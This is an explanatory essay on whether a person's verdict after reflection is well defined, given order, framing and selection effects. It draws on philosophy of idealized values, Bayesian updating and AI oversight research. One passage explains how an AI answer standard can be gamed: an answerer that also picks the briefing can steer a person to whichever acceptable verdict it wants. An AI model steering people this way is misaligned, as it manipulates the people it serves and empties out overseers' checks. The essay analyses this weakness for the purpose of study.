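# Whether a person's verdict after reflection is well defined when the order, framing and selection of information can change it

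## What it means to answer with what a person would conclude on reflection

A reflective verdict is the conclusion a person would reach on a question after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over for a long time. Moral philosophers have long used the idea to define what is good for someone as, roughly, what that person would want if they fully understood the options. Artificial intelligence researchers have adopted it because they need a standard for the answers of a system that knows more than the people who consult it. One candidate standard counts an answer as correct if it matches the reflective verdict of the person who asked. We call an AI held to this standard an answerer.

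Both uses assume that there is something the person would conclude. This is open to doubt, because people draw different conclusions from the same material when its order or wording changes, and also when someone leaves part of it out. If long reflection does not remove these differences, "what the person would conclude" may describe several answers or none, and whoever supplies the material may be able to choose among them.

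### Why ask about reflection at all

The simplest reason to answer with what a person would conclude on reflection is that present opinions often rest on ignorance. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request but leave him disappointed. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

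Missing facts are the easiest problem for reflection to correct. *On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes eight people whose present attitudes seem open to correction. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot, so his problem is the same as Fred's. Denny already knows that the $10,000 he is about to spend on a grand piano could be expected to save several lives, but he would give the money away if he pictured those lives more vividly. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays each time she swaps her ticket for one she prefers. She would make her ranking consistent if she thought about the cost. Carlsmith observes that Alfred's is about the only one of the eight cases that can be resolved just by correcting a factual mistake. In the others,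 the person has to choose among things they already know or want, which leaves more room for the outcome to depend on how they reflect.

Another reason to answer this way is that an AI's picture of the world may not fit the person's concepts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes reasons for action that come from statistical patterns in a large body of data and can't be stated briefly in natural language. Suppose an AI drafts a contract of several thousand pages, another of the paper's examples, and the client asks whether it is fair. The system may have nothing inside it that corresponds to what the client means by "fair", so its own opinion might answer a different question. What the client would say after a patient explanation of the contract is at least an answer in the client's terms. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable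 Oversight* (2025) gives an idealized mathematical version of this. The human and the AI each have an ontology, a stock of concepts for describing events, and a linear map translates one into the other. If the human could use that map to understand the AI's thoughts, the ambiguity in the human's feedback would disappear. In practice, someone has to do the translating and choose the words.

The idea is older than AI. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces it to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered identifying a man's future good with what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. In 1971 John Rawls proposed that a person's good is determined by the plan he would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Peter Railton added a step in 1986, defining a person's good as what he would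 want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors of reasoning. The extra step is needed because fully informed people have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the times, but his fully informed double already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Yudkowsky later extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and he proposed it as the starting instruction for a superintelligence.

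Recent work on human oversight of AI applies the same idea more practically. Amplified oversight uses AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, sets the goal that a human's feedback should be as good as it would be if that human understood every reason the AI had for its output and could reflect without limit. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, go further in an online discussion of their oversight research. They say that if no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action is by definition out of line with human values. A commenter objected that human conclusions shift with half-arbitrary changes to people's reading lists and to the framing of arguments, and asked how that is compatible with a single notion of accuracy. The researchers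 answered that people would still have to check whatever values an AI had learned. That is a fair point about who does the checking, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question.

### The verdict as a function

It helps to write down what the verdict depends on. Let

V(p, b, q)

be the verdict that person p reaches on question q after briefing b. A briefing is the whole sequence of material the person takes in beforehand: which items, in what order, in what words. Some rule has to say which briefings are acceptable. It might admit only true statements, insist that nothing important is missing, and exclude drugs and exhaustion. Such a rule, together with any improvements it makes to the person's memory or patience, is an idealization procedure. Write B for the set of briefings it accepts. Then "what p would conclude about q" names one answer only if

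V(p, b, q) = V(p, b′, q) for every b and b′ in B.

When two acceptable briefings give different results, the verdict is path dependent.

The size of B matters a great deal. A rule strict enough to admit only one briefing makes the equation true automatically, but the rule then needs defending. A looser rule admits disputed items. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her may call it brainwashing and want it kept out of B. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes. Since her verdict depends on whether she has read the novel, it cannot settle whether the novel belongs in B.

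The equation also requires V to have a value. Suppose a briefing is a series of items, and let v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on be the person's opinion after each one. A verdict exists on that briefing if the sequence settles, meaning that after some item the opinion never changes again. It may not settle, since someone wondering whether to have children might change their mind with each new conversation for as long as the conversations last. Yudkowsky describes a related problem, which he calls muddle, in a person who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he did not get one.

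Uniqueness is a separate requirement, that different briefings lead a person to settle on the same opinion. Someone who reads the Stoics at twenty and the hedonists at forty may settle firmly on one opinion, but might have settled just as firmly on another had they read the books in the opposite order. Yudkowsky suspected that if Fred, a hunter-gatherer in the fuller story, had the years of schooling he would need to write an AI himself, he would write different AIs in different branches of his future. Convergence, in which different briefings lead to the same verdict once they are long enough, requires both existence and uniqueness.

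Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the end point of moral reflection, the state in which a person has adjusted general principles and judgements about cases until they agree. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, quotes his warning that this state is not necessarily stable, since further cases may upset it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls also conceded that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect which principles the person ends up with.

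A computer model shows that a reflective equilibrium can exist without being unique. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated agents who hold opinions on a few sentences linked by valid arguments. In one illustration, an agent thinks that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, then meets the principle that nobody may save five people by killing one. The agent can drop the opinion or look for another principle. Each simulated agent revises its theory and opinions in turn to raise a score, which rewards opinions that fit the theory and stay near the starting point, and theories that derive many sentences from few principles. Of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, an optimal state in which the theory accounts for all the opinions and nothing else. Almost half led to none, though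 this standard is demanding. Of the 13,621, 10,440 led to exactly one equilibrium and 3,181 to several, although the diverging runs differed only in how the program broke ties between equally good revisions. The model has only seven sentences and their negations, and Freivogel expects more branching in real inquiries, which can easily involve over a hundred sentences.

Agreement between different people is harder to reach. In the same model, Freivogel found 2,444 pairs of starting points that each led to a single equilibrium, but only 648 of those pairs arrived at the same one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, likewise found that a simulated community has great difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria, even when every member reaches one.

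### Order, framing and selection

An order effect is a change in the verdict caused only by presenting the same items in a different order. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers vary the order of the flavours and have the taster cleanse the palate between them, because otherwise a trace of toothpaste could spoil whichever flavour came first.

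A framing effect comes only from describing the same facts differently. A shopper who passes over mince labelled "20 per cent fat" may buy the same mince when the label reads "80 per cent lean". A selection effect comes from which true facts the briefing includes. A tenant who hears about a flat's morning light and short walk to the station will think better of it than one who hears about the damp, though both accounts are true. In ordinary life, order, framing and selection overlap. For example, mentioning the damp only on page forty has almost the same effect as leaving it out.

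Some of this variation is harmless. Two people may read different things because of what the library had on the shelf that week. Nobody chose either reading list for the verdict it would produce, and if the question is which ice cream to buy, the verdict matters little. The variation may not be harmless when the informer, meaning the person or AI who chooses the briefing, has an interest in the outcome. Choosing a briefing because of the verdict it will produce is steering. Few people would object to a doctor steering a smoker by opening with the facts most likely to make them quit. Objectionable steering is manipulation, but people disagree about what makes it objectionable.

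Suppose one acceptable briefing in a hundred leads a person to answer "yes". If the briefing is picked at random, "yes" is rare enough to look like noise. But an informer who wants a "yes", can predict V and may pick any briefing in B will get it every time. The share of briefings that lead to a verdict is therefore a poor guide to how often people will reach it when an interested informer picks the briefing. An answerer that also does the informing can give any answer that some acceptable briefing would produce, then make that answer correct by supplying that briefing.

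### Questions with an answer of their own

How serious a problem path dependence is depends on the question. Some questions, such as whether a glass holds water or bleach, have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A person's verdict is then only evidence of the answer. If two briefings lead to opposite verdicts, one of the verdicts is wrong, and the person is a less reliable judge than they seemed. A standard built on V can still lead an answerer astray, because it would reward the answerer for matching a mistaken verdict about the bleach.

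An independent answer also gives researchers a way to compare briefings. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for fact-checking AI outputs. The assistant improved their accuracy, but showing its explanation, confidence and label made them rely on it too much, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The researchers could call one presentation better because they could check people's verdicts against the facts. If the question had been whether to have children, they might have found the same shifts but would have had no independent answer to check the verdicts against.

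The philosopher David Enoch turns this contrast into an objection, which Sobel sets out. Putting fresh batteries in a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, fresh batteries would not make the watch more accurate. Enoch concludes that those who define a person's good by an idealized verdict have no good reason to idealize. Sobel replies that there is a good reason, because information gives the person a more accurate understanding of what each option would be like. This is a good defence of informing people, but it does not help to choose between two briefings that describe the options equally accurately and differ only in order.

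If a person's verdict after reflection is all that makes an answer right, then changing the order, framing or selection of information can change which answer is right. On the view that Carlsmith examines, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would value it after idealization. If two acceptable briefings lead to opposite verdicts, this view implies that the same thing is both valuable and not valuable relative to the same person, unless a rule is added for choosing between the briefings. Muehlhauser and Williamson conclude that a definition of a person's good has to give an unambiguous answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out what is good for them only has to be reasonably accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether the right answers to moral questions depend on people's verdicts in this way.

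Four views of the reflective verdict respond to this difficulty. The first holds that each person has a single verdict on a question, and that order and framing effects are deviations from it. The second, which draws on objections that Sobel and Connie Rosati raised in the 1990s, holds that there is no verdict until the person has considered a particular selection of information in a particular order and framing. The third, more permissive view holds that the verdict is the set of all conclusions that acceptable briefings would produce. An answerer can then safely assert only what those conclusions have in common, much as Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. The fourth fixes one idealization procedure in advance and defines the verdict as its result.

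## The view that there is one verdict and order effects are errors

On this view, each person has a single reflective verdict, because what someone ought to believe depends on all the evidence they have, whatever order it came in. If a judge would convict when the prosecution speaks first and acquit when the defence does, one of the two judgements is mistaken, even if nobody can yet say which. People who hold this view can admit that order effects are common and still treat them as errors. Someone who adds a column of figures from the top and gets 412, then from the bottom and gets 421, adds it again rather than concluding that the column has two sums.

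The Commutativity of Evidence Principle, as the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008) calls it in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, holds that the order in which people acquire evidence makes no difference to what it is reasonable for them to believe. To show its appeal, Kelly imagines a dogmatist who, having formed an opinion, dismisses all later evidence against it as misleading. If two equally reliable authorities disagree about a hypothesis, the dogmatist will believe whichever one they consult first, and they may have chosen that one perhaps only because its office was closer to home. Dogmatists who know their own habits must admit that they would now believe the opposite if they had gone to the other office first. It is hard to stay very confident in an opinion after admitting that, so prolonged reflection should expose the mistake.

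### Why conditioning ignores order

Bayesian conditioning, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, obeys the principle automatically. A person begins with probabilities spread over all the possibilities. On learning that something is true, they strike out the possibilities it excludes and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes, scale up the rest until they add up to 1 again. Striking out what E₁ excludes and then what E₂ excludes leaves the same possibilities as doing it the other way round, and the scaling keeps their proportions. The final probability of a hypothesis H is therefore

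P(H | E₁, E₂) = P(H and E₁ and E₂) / P(E₁ and E₂)

whichever item came first.

This is easier to see with odds. Each item multiplies the odds on H by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the item is if H is true than if H is false. Suppose the odds start even, and one item has a ratio of 3 and the other 1/2. With the favourable item first, the probability of H rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then falls to 0.6. With the unfavourable item first, it falls to 0.33 and then rises to 0.6. Either way, the odds end at 1 × 3 × 1/2, or three to two. If the items are not independent, the person has to calculate the second item's ratio given the first item, but the product is still the same in either order.

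In this example, a person who hears only one of the items stops at 0.75 or 0.33 and makes no error either way, so an informer who may leave something out can put a perfect reasoner on either side of even odds. Under the principle, order effects are errors, and so are framing effects when the two descriptions convey the same facts, but a selection effect need not be one. A single verdict therefore also requires a briefing that contains everything relevant.

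Order can itself be evidence. A tenant who notices that the landlord left the damp until last may reasonably trust the rest of the landlord's account less. This is consistent with the principle, because the landlord's choice of order is one more fact for the tenant to consider.

### Evidence that leaves a person unsure

Conditioning applies when a person becomes certain of something. Often experience only makes it more or less likely. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965: the experience gives the person a new probability p for some statement A, and every other probability follows from it by

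P_new(H) = P(H | A) × p + P(H | not-A) × (1 − p).

Unlike conditioning, this rule can give different answers depending on the order of the updates. Suppose someone thinks that a neighbour being at home and her car being in the drive usually go together. They give a probability of 40 per cent to both being true, 40 per cent to neither, and 10 per cent to each being true without the other. A noise through the wall then leaves them 80 per cent confident that she is at home, and a glance through fog leaves them 30 per cent confident that the car is there.

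| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise first: P(A) becomes 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Then the glance: P(B) becomes 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Glance first: P(B) becomes 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Then the noise: P(A) becomes 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

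If the noise comes first, the person ends up 63 per cent confident that the neighbour is in and 30 per cent confident about the car. If the glance comes first, the figures are 80 and 52 per cent. Several philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Bas van Fraassen, have objected to Jeffrey's rule because of this.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replied that the two sequences don't contain the same experiences. In the first, the glance lowers the probability of the car from 68 per cent, where the noise had left it, to 30. In the second, the glance lowers it only from 50 to 30. The look through the fog must have been clearer in the first sequence to produce the larger drop. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, made this precise using the Bayes factor, which is the new odds divided by the old. The glance has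 a factor of 0.20 in one order and 0.43 in the other, while the noise has a factor of 4 in one and about 6.5 in the other. Wagner showed that if the same learning always has the same Bayes factor, the order doesn't affect the result. In the neighbour example, a factor of 4 for the noise and 0.43 for the glance give 71 per cent for the neighbour and 48 per cent for the car in both orders.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell also held that "noncommutativity is not a real problem for successive Jeffrey updating", a remark quoted in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021). That paper develops a method for repeating such updates as data come in, and finds that the order affects the opinions along the way but not the limit they approach. But in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2019), Cassell argues that Lange's defence makes the inputs to Jeffrey's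 rule defective compared with those of ordinary conditioning. In her view, the rule fails either because its inputs don't commute or because the things that do commute are the wrong kind of input.

This dispute matters for the reflective verdict because much of what moves people when they reflect is uncertain in this way. An argument may seem fairly convincing, or a vivid description may make one outcome look worse. Wagner's result guarantees the same verdict in either order only if each item carries the same weight wherever it comes. Suppose an argument strikes someone as strong on Monday but would have struck them as weak on Friday, after a week's reading. If that is a mistake, there may still be a single verdict. But if Lange is right that a changed order can mean changed experiences, the person has had two different experiences of one argument, and the principle gives no reason to expect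 them to lead to the same verdict. This defence of Jeffrey's rule therefore also implies that a good deal of path dependence may not be an error.

### When further evidence brings opinions together

Even two people who condition perfectly on the same evidence will usually disagree afterwards if they started with different probabilities. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this disagreement fades under certain conditions. Their result also bears on whether the second half of a briefing can remove differences that the first half made to one person's opinions.

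QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents the theorem for two agents, with probabilities P and Q, who condition on the same endless stream of data. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does, then with probability 1 according to Q, the agents' forecasts of the entire future merge in total variation. This means that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one future event shrinks to zero. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both agents expect their forecasts to merge.

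Two observers watch a coin that lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time. One is nearly sure of the lower figure and the other is nearly sure of the higher, but neither rules out the other figure. After a few hundred tosses they will almost certainly agree. If instead one is completely certain that the coin is fair and the other is completely certain that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, no number of tosses will change either one's mind.

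*Compatible Measures and Merging* proves that a weaker kind of merging, agreement about the near future, occurs in many cases without absolute continuity, including those where one agent's opinion is spread out around the other's. For example, an observer who thinks every bias of a coin equally likely gives zero probability to its being exactly fair, but if it is fair, the observer's forecasts of the next toss will still approach one half.

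Human reflection could fail to meet these conditions in several ways. Two briefings that contain different books are not the same stream of evidence. People also fail to consider some hypotheses, which in effect gives those hypotheses zero probability, and conditioning on later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. The evidence may also be uncertain. Simon Huttegger (2015) extended the theorem to a form of Jeffrey's rule in which the evidence is uncertain but solid, and found that merging does not hold in general when the evidence is less solid.

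Even when people see the same evidence, they don't reliably come to agree. Kelly discusses a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Both sides considered the studies they disliked, but became more confident in their original views. People in such experiments tend to examine opposing evidence more closely and therefore find more flaws in it. Some of these flaws are real, so someone who reads a study after forming an opinion may notice something that a neutral reader misses. A defender of the single verdict can answer that a full briefing would point out the flaws in every study to everyone.

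The theorem is about forecasts, which is the biggest gap, at least for moral questions. Whether the death penalty deters murder affects future murder statistics, but whether it is just may not affect any statistic. Two people could agree about everything that will ever happen and still disagree permanently about whether the death penalty is just.

### Schoolrooms and graduate schools

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most people make the mistake that the principle forbids and ought to correct it. In *Evidence Order Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that schools teach children that their own nation has been unusually justified in its wars. The children later find out that schools abroad do the same for other nations. Hanson thinks they are right to suspect that they would still mostly side with their own nation after sitting through all the foreign lessons, so their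 beliefs depend on which lessons came first.

Order affects educated adults as well as small children. Hanson says that academics' opinions on the main questions in their fields tend to depend on where they went to graduate school, and that working through another school's lectures and problem sets would not, on average, bring them to a neutral middle view. He accepts some random variation and asks only that beliefs not depend on order in substantial and predictable ways. He also thinks people can begin correcting themselves without taking the other school's courses, because a summary of what others learned contains most of the relevant information.

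A reader's comment under the post accepts that the order of two bodies of evidence shouldn't matter to someone who has carefully considered both. But the commenter argues that this doesn't mean someone who has considered only one should move towards the opinion of people who have considered only the other. On this view, nobody should move towards the beliefs of the Heaven's Gate cult just because its members had seen different things. The commenter's reason is that people can check whether their own conclusions follow from their own evidence, but can't check this for strangers, who may be repeating whatever their group expects of them. The commenter makes an exception for true experts in demanding fields such as physics.

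The objection is a good one against adjusting one's opinions now on the strength of a summary. It is weaker against the idea of a single reflective verdict, since the imagined person has time to go through all the lessons. But that person still lacks a method of correction, because discovering that another route would have led to the opposite view shows that something went wrong but not where.

A person who tries to remove an order effect by splitting the difference will bring it back if they do so one step at a time. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* gives the example of Anna, who is 50 per cent confident that the local cinema is showing *The Hobbit*. She consults two equally reliable friends, moving halfway to each friend's opinion in turn. If she talks first to Beccy, who is at 10 per cent, and then to Claire, who is at 90, she ends at 60 per cent. If she talks to Claire first,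 she ends at 40. The second conversation counts for more because the second averaging halves the weight of the first friend's opinion. Averaging all three opinions at once would give 50 per cent, provided Anna remembers her original opinion.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue that order-independence strongly favours a different method, multiplying the odds. Under this method, someone at 40 per cent who reads a columnist at 80 per cent moves to 73 per cent instead of 60. Anna would finish at 50 per cent in either order. But multiplication treats the other opinion as fresh evidence. If two friends each reach 80 per cent from the same newspaper article, multiplying their odds takes them to 94 per cent, though neither has told the other anything new. To choose the right remedy, people need to know how much of their evidence they share with those who influence them, and hardly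 anyone knows that about their childhood influences.

### Whether values would converge

Hanson says all this applies to values as well. Early experiences shape values through what a child sees and hears, so he regards a person's values as estimates that are drawn from information and can be wrong. Some people reply that the person those experiences formed is the real one, and that correcting for them would be a kind of self-rejection. Hanson thinks this sounds like an excuse for keeping one's mistakes.

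His argument works only if there is something for the estimates to get right or wrong. A pupil who learns at school that her country has never started a war may be wrong. But a child who grows up by the sea and comes to love it has not obviously inferred anything, nor is it obvious that a child from the mountains who loves something else has made a mistake.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) offered a way to fill this gap, which Smith restates and then rejects in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). The original proposal was that something is desirable if everyone would want it for its own sake once their beliefs were free of ignorance and error and their desires were coherent and unified. On this view, a desire that only some such people would have is arbitrary. Smith meant "everyone" to cover every possible rational being, not just every actual human, because the inhabitants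 of a world who all happened to care only about pleasure would agree by accident.

If Smith was right, each person would have a single set of moral verdicts, because everyone would reach the same ones whatever route their reflection took. Smith expected this because moral argument changes what people believe to be desirable, and their desires tend to follow. As arguments improve, people should become less inclined to accept claims that gain no support from them. He also thought history supported his view, since argument had helped to end moral disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's.

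Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, doubted that past moral agreement supports Smith's claim of convergence. Much of that agreement came from bad arguments, religious authority, or pressure on people in no position to object. It also arose mostly among people who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

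Sobel also questioned how much convergence there could be. Smith's answer to differences in taste was that rational people could all agree that anyone who likes beer has a reason to choose beer and anyone who likes wine has a reason to choose wine. But some preferences are ideals, which people want to live up to even in circumstances where they would no longer care about them. Most people who oppose cruelty do not want to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Some people feel this way about dressing fashionably, which others consider a matter of taste. Full convergence would require everyone to agree on which preferences are ideals and to share those ideals.

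Smith now accepts a different objection. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises carefully and reject them for reasons they find satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, while Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who judges them by principles people could justify to one another. One of them may have relied on premises that deserve no credence, but Smith could not say which without knowing what is desirable, and convergence was supposed to establish that. In 1994 he blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now concedes that he could not identify either without already assuming what is desirable.

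Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. If two people begin with the same intuitions but disagree about what coherence requires of them, at most one is right, whereas people who begin with different intuitions may both reason faultlessly and still reach different verdicts. An order effect could produce either kind. If someone misses an implication because they were tired by the end of a long book, more reflection should fix the error. But if the first book they read changes which intuitions they are confident of, there may be no error to fix.

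Smith still defends convergence, with a new argument that starts from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent would very reliably do what they have reason to do, and could not if their later self or other people were liable to interfere. Smith concludes that all ideal agents must want everyone to be able to learn about the world and act on their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone doing so. If the argument succeeds, it gives every rational agent two desires in common, which they still have to balance against their other desires. The shared desires may settle whether to enslave someone, but they are unlikely to settle whether to have children.

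In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. One reason for hope is that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts, and AI could clear up factual and logical errors. It might even let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods.

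They nonetheless expect far less convergence than this suggests. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and this agreement may not last once people have plenty of both. People can also seem to agree because they are under pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have so far done very little moral reflection, so small differences between their views could become large ones as they reflect more.

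Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument depends on whether moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks. If they do, reflection is more likely to lead people to the same beliefs, though the truth may strike them as so strange that they don't act on it. Shared beliefs would still support the view that there is one verdict, because that view is about what people would conclude, not what they would do. If there are no independent answers, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect agreement, because ethics contains too many "free parameters". Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

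The method of reflection also has free parameters, including how much weight to give intuitions against a simple theory, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far a person is willing to move from their present values. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss differences between people, but one person could also make these choices differently depending on what they read first. A student who first reads a persuasive defence of simple theories may learn to distrust her intuitions and then discount every counterexample she meets. If she had met the counterexamples first, she might have learned to distrust simple theories. In both cases she could end up consistent and knowing all the same facts, and she could not use the rule that beliefs should fit the total evidence to work out which way of weighing it was the mistake.

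## The view that no verdict exists until a path is taken

A student might come to distrust her intuitions because she read a defence of simple theories first. This is a mistake only if she should have reached a different conclusion, which some philosophers deny. They think she had no verdict before she began to read, and that the order of her reading helped produce one.

In much of ordinary life, what people come to value depends on the path they take. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met somebody else, he would now care about other things, and it would be odd to ask which of the two lives contained the miscalculation. People who hold this view think long and careful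 reflection may work the same way. In the notation for verdicts, V(p, b, q) has a value once someone fixes the briefing b, but V(p, q), the verdict with no briefing specified, is undefined.

The view allows that people can be plainly wrong. Someone who drinks petrol believing it is gin is mistaken on any account, and a column of figures still has one sum. The view concerns questions on which a person still has something to decide, given the facts.

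Carlsmith compares people with a robot called Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into a particular slot in its software. That slot contains Clippy's values, whatever it goes on to do. An engineer could give Clippy any amount of knowledge and intelligence and check at each stage that its goal was still to maximize paperclips. People have no such slot, only a mix of desires, habits and half-formed principles. Idealization has to create their values, so nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it kept those values the same.

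### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

Psychologists have evidence that even simple preferences can form when someone asks about them. One bet might give an 80 per cent chance of winning $2 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $1, and another a 20 per cent chance of winning $9 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 50 cents. Each is worth $1.40 on average. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people tended to choose the safer bet to play but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List 2004) describes how the psychologists repeated the study in a casino. With bets like these, 81 per cent of the players who chose the safer one asked more money for the other. Some players kept paying the experimenters to swap one bet for the other without ever playing either.

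The effect also occurs in choices that don't involve risk. In another experiment that Gold and List describe, people compared two candidates for an engineering job on technical knowledge and human relations. Of those who saw all the scores and chose between the candidates, 65 per cent took the one with more technical knowledge. Others had to supply a missing score that would make the two candidates equally suitable, and their answers implied that only 34 per cent rated the more technical candidate higher. Both tasks seem to be fair ways to find out whom someone prefers, and neither is obviously more accurate.

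Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of research to argue that people construct many preferences on the spot, and that eliciting a preference influences it. Choosing also often leads people to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Some researchers model question-order effects with mathematics borrowed from quantum theory, in which the order of two measurements can affect their results because the first changes what the second measures. Bayesian conditioning does not allow for this, because it assumes that learning a piece of information does not change what the information is about.

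People were asked for quick answers about the bets and the job candidates and had little reason to think hard, so their answers are weak evidence about what years of reflection would do. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish momentary wants from longer commitments and from abstract values such as security and benevolence, which tend to last longer. Someone might invent a price for a bet on the spot and still have firm views about cruelty. Extending the idea to reflective verdicts therefore requires a separate argument, which philosophers found by asking what the fully informed person would have to be like.

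### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sidgwick's version of the standard requires "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining each thing would be like. In separate articles published between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb doubted that anyone could have such a forecast for all the lives open to them. Sobel later wrote that if idealization cannot guarantee this forecast, the best reason for idealizing is lost.

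Velleman was responding to Richard Brandt, who in 1979 had proposed testing a person's desires by having the person consider the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. But a person can represent the same fact in many ways, and some affect desires more than others. A smoker can learn about the risk of lung cancer from a table of death rates, a photograph or an afternoon on a hospital ward. All three may convey the same risk but leave the smoker with quite different desires. Asking for the most vivid version doesn't settle the matter, because someone could also give a very vivid account of the first cigarette of the day. Supplying every version doesn't help either, because someone would still have to decide how many photographs to show for each table, and which to show last. On this argument, more information can't remove the effect of framing, because information always has to be presented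 in some form.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. A person can learn some of what they need to know about a life only by living it, so a perfect forecast seems to require trying out every life. If the ideal adviser tries them one after another, the earlier lives change what the adviser can experience in the later ones. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't find out what the next would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

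The amnesia model is an attempt to avoid this problem. The adviser forgets each life before starting the next, then recovers all the memories at the end and compares the lives. But the adviser also forms opinions along the way, and may rank the lives differently after living as a monk than after living as a gambler. The theory has no rule for deciding which ranking counts as the person's own. Recovering every memory at once does not obviously provide one, since it adds another ranking, which may depend on which memories came back most strongly.

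One could reply that Sobel asks for too much. People usually compare holidays and ice creams well enough from imperfect memory, and a powerful enough mind might compare whole lives the same way. This reasonably defends treating the adviser's opinion as evidence of which life is better. But if the adviser's preference is what makes a life good, a ranking distorted by the order in which the adviser considers the lives would be correct, and so would the opposite ranking produced by a different order.

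Rosati objects that to appreciate a life fully, one already has to be a certain sort of person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Living sympathetically develops sensibilities that living obtusely stifles, whereas someone who tries liquorice ice cream keeps their earlier tastes and can still compare it with peach. An adviser able to appreciate both lives would have to change personality to suit each one, and Rosati doubts that such a being would have enough personality of its own to prefer one life to the other.

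She also doubts that the person would have reason to care what the adviser wants. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to grasp how this feels to the friends, and may then want the person to stop. But a person without empathy may be as unmoved by this advice as someone who hates chocolate would be on hearing that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of themselves recommends the chocolate pie.

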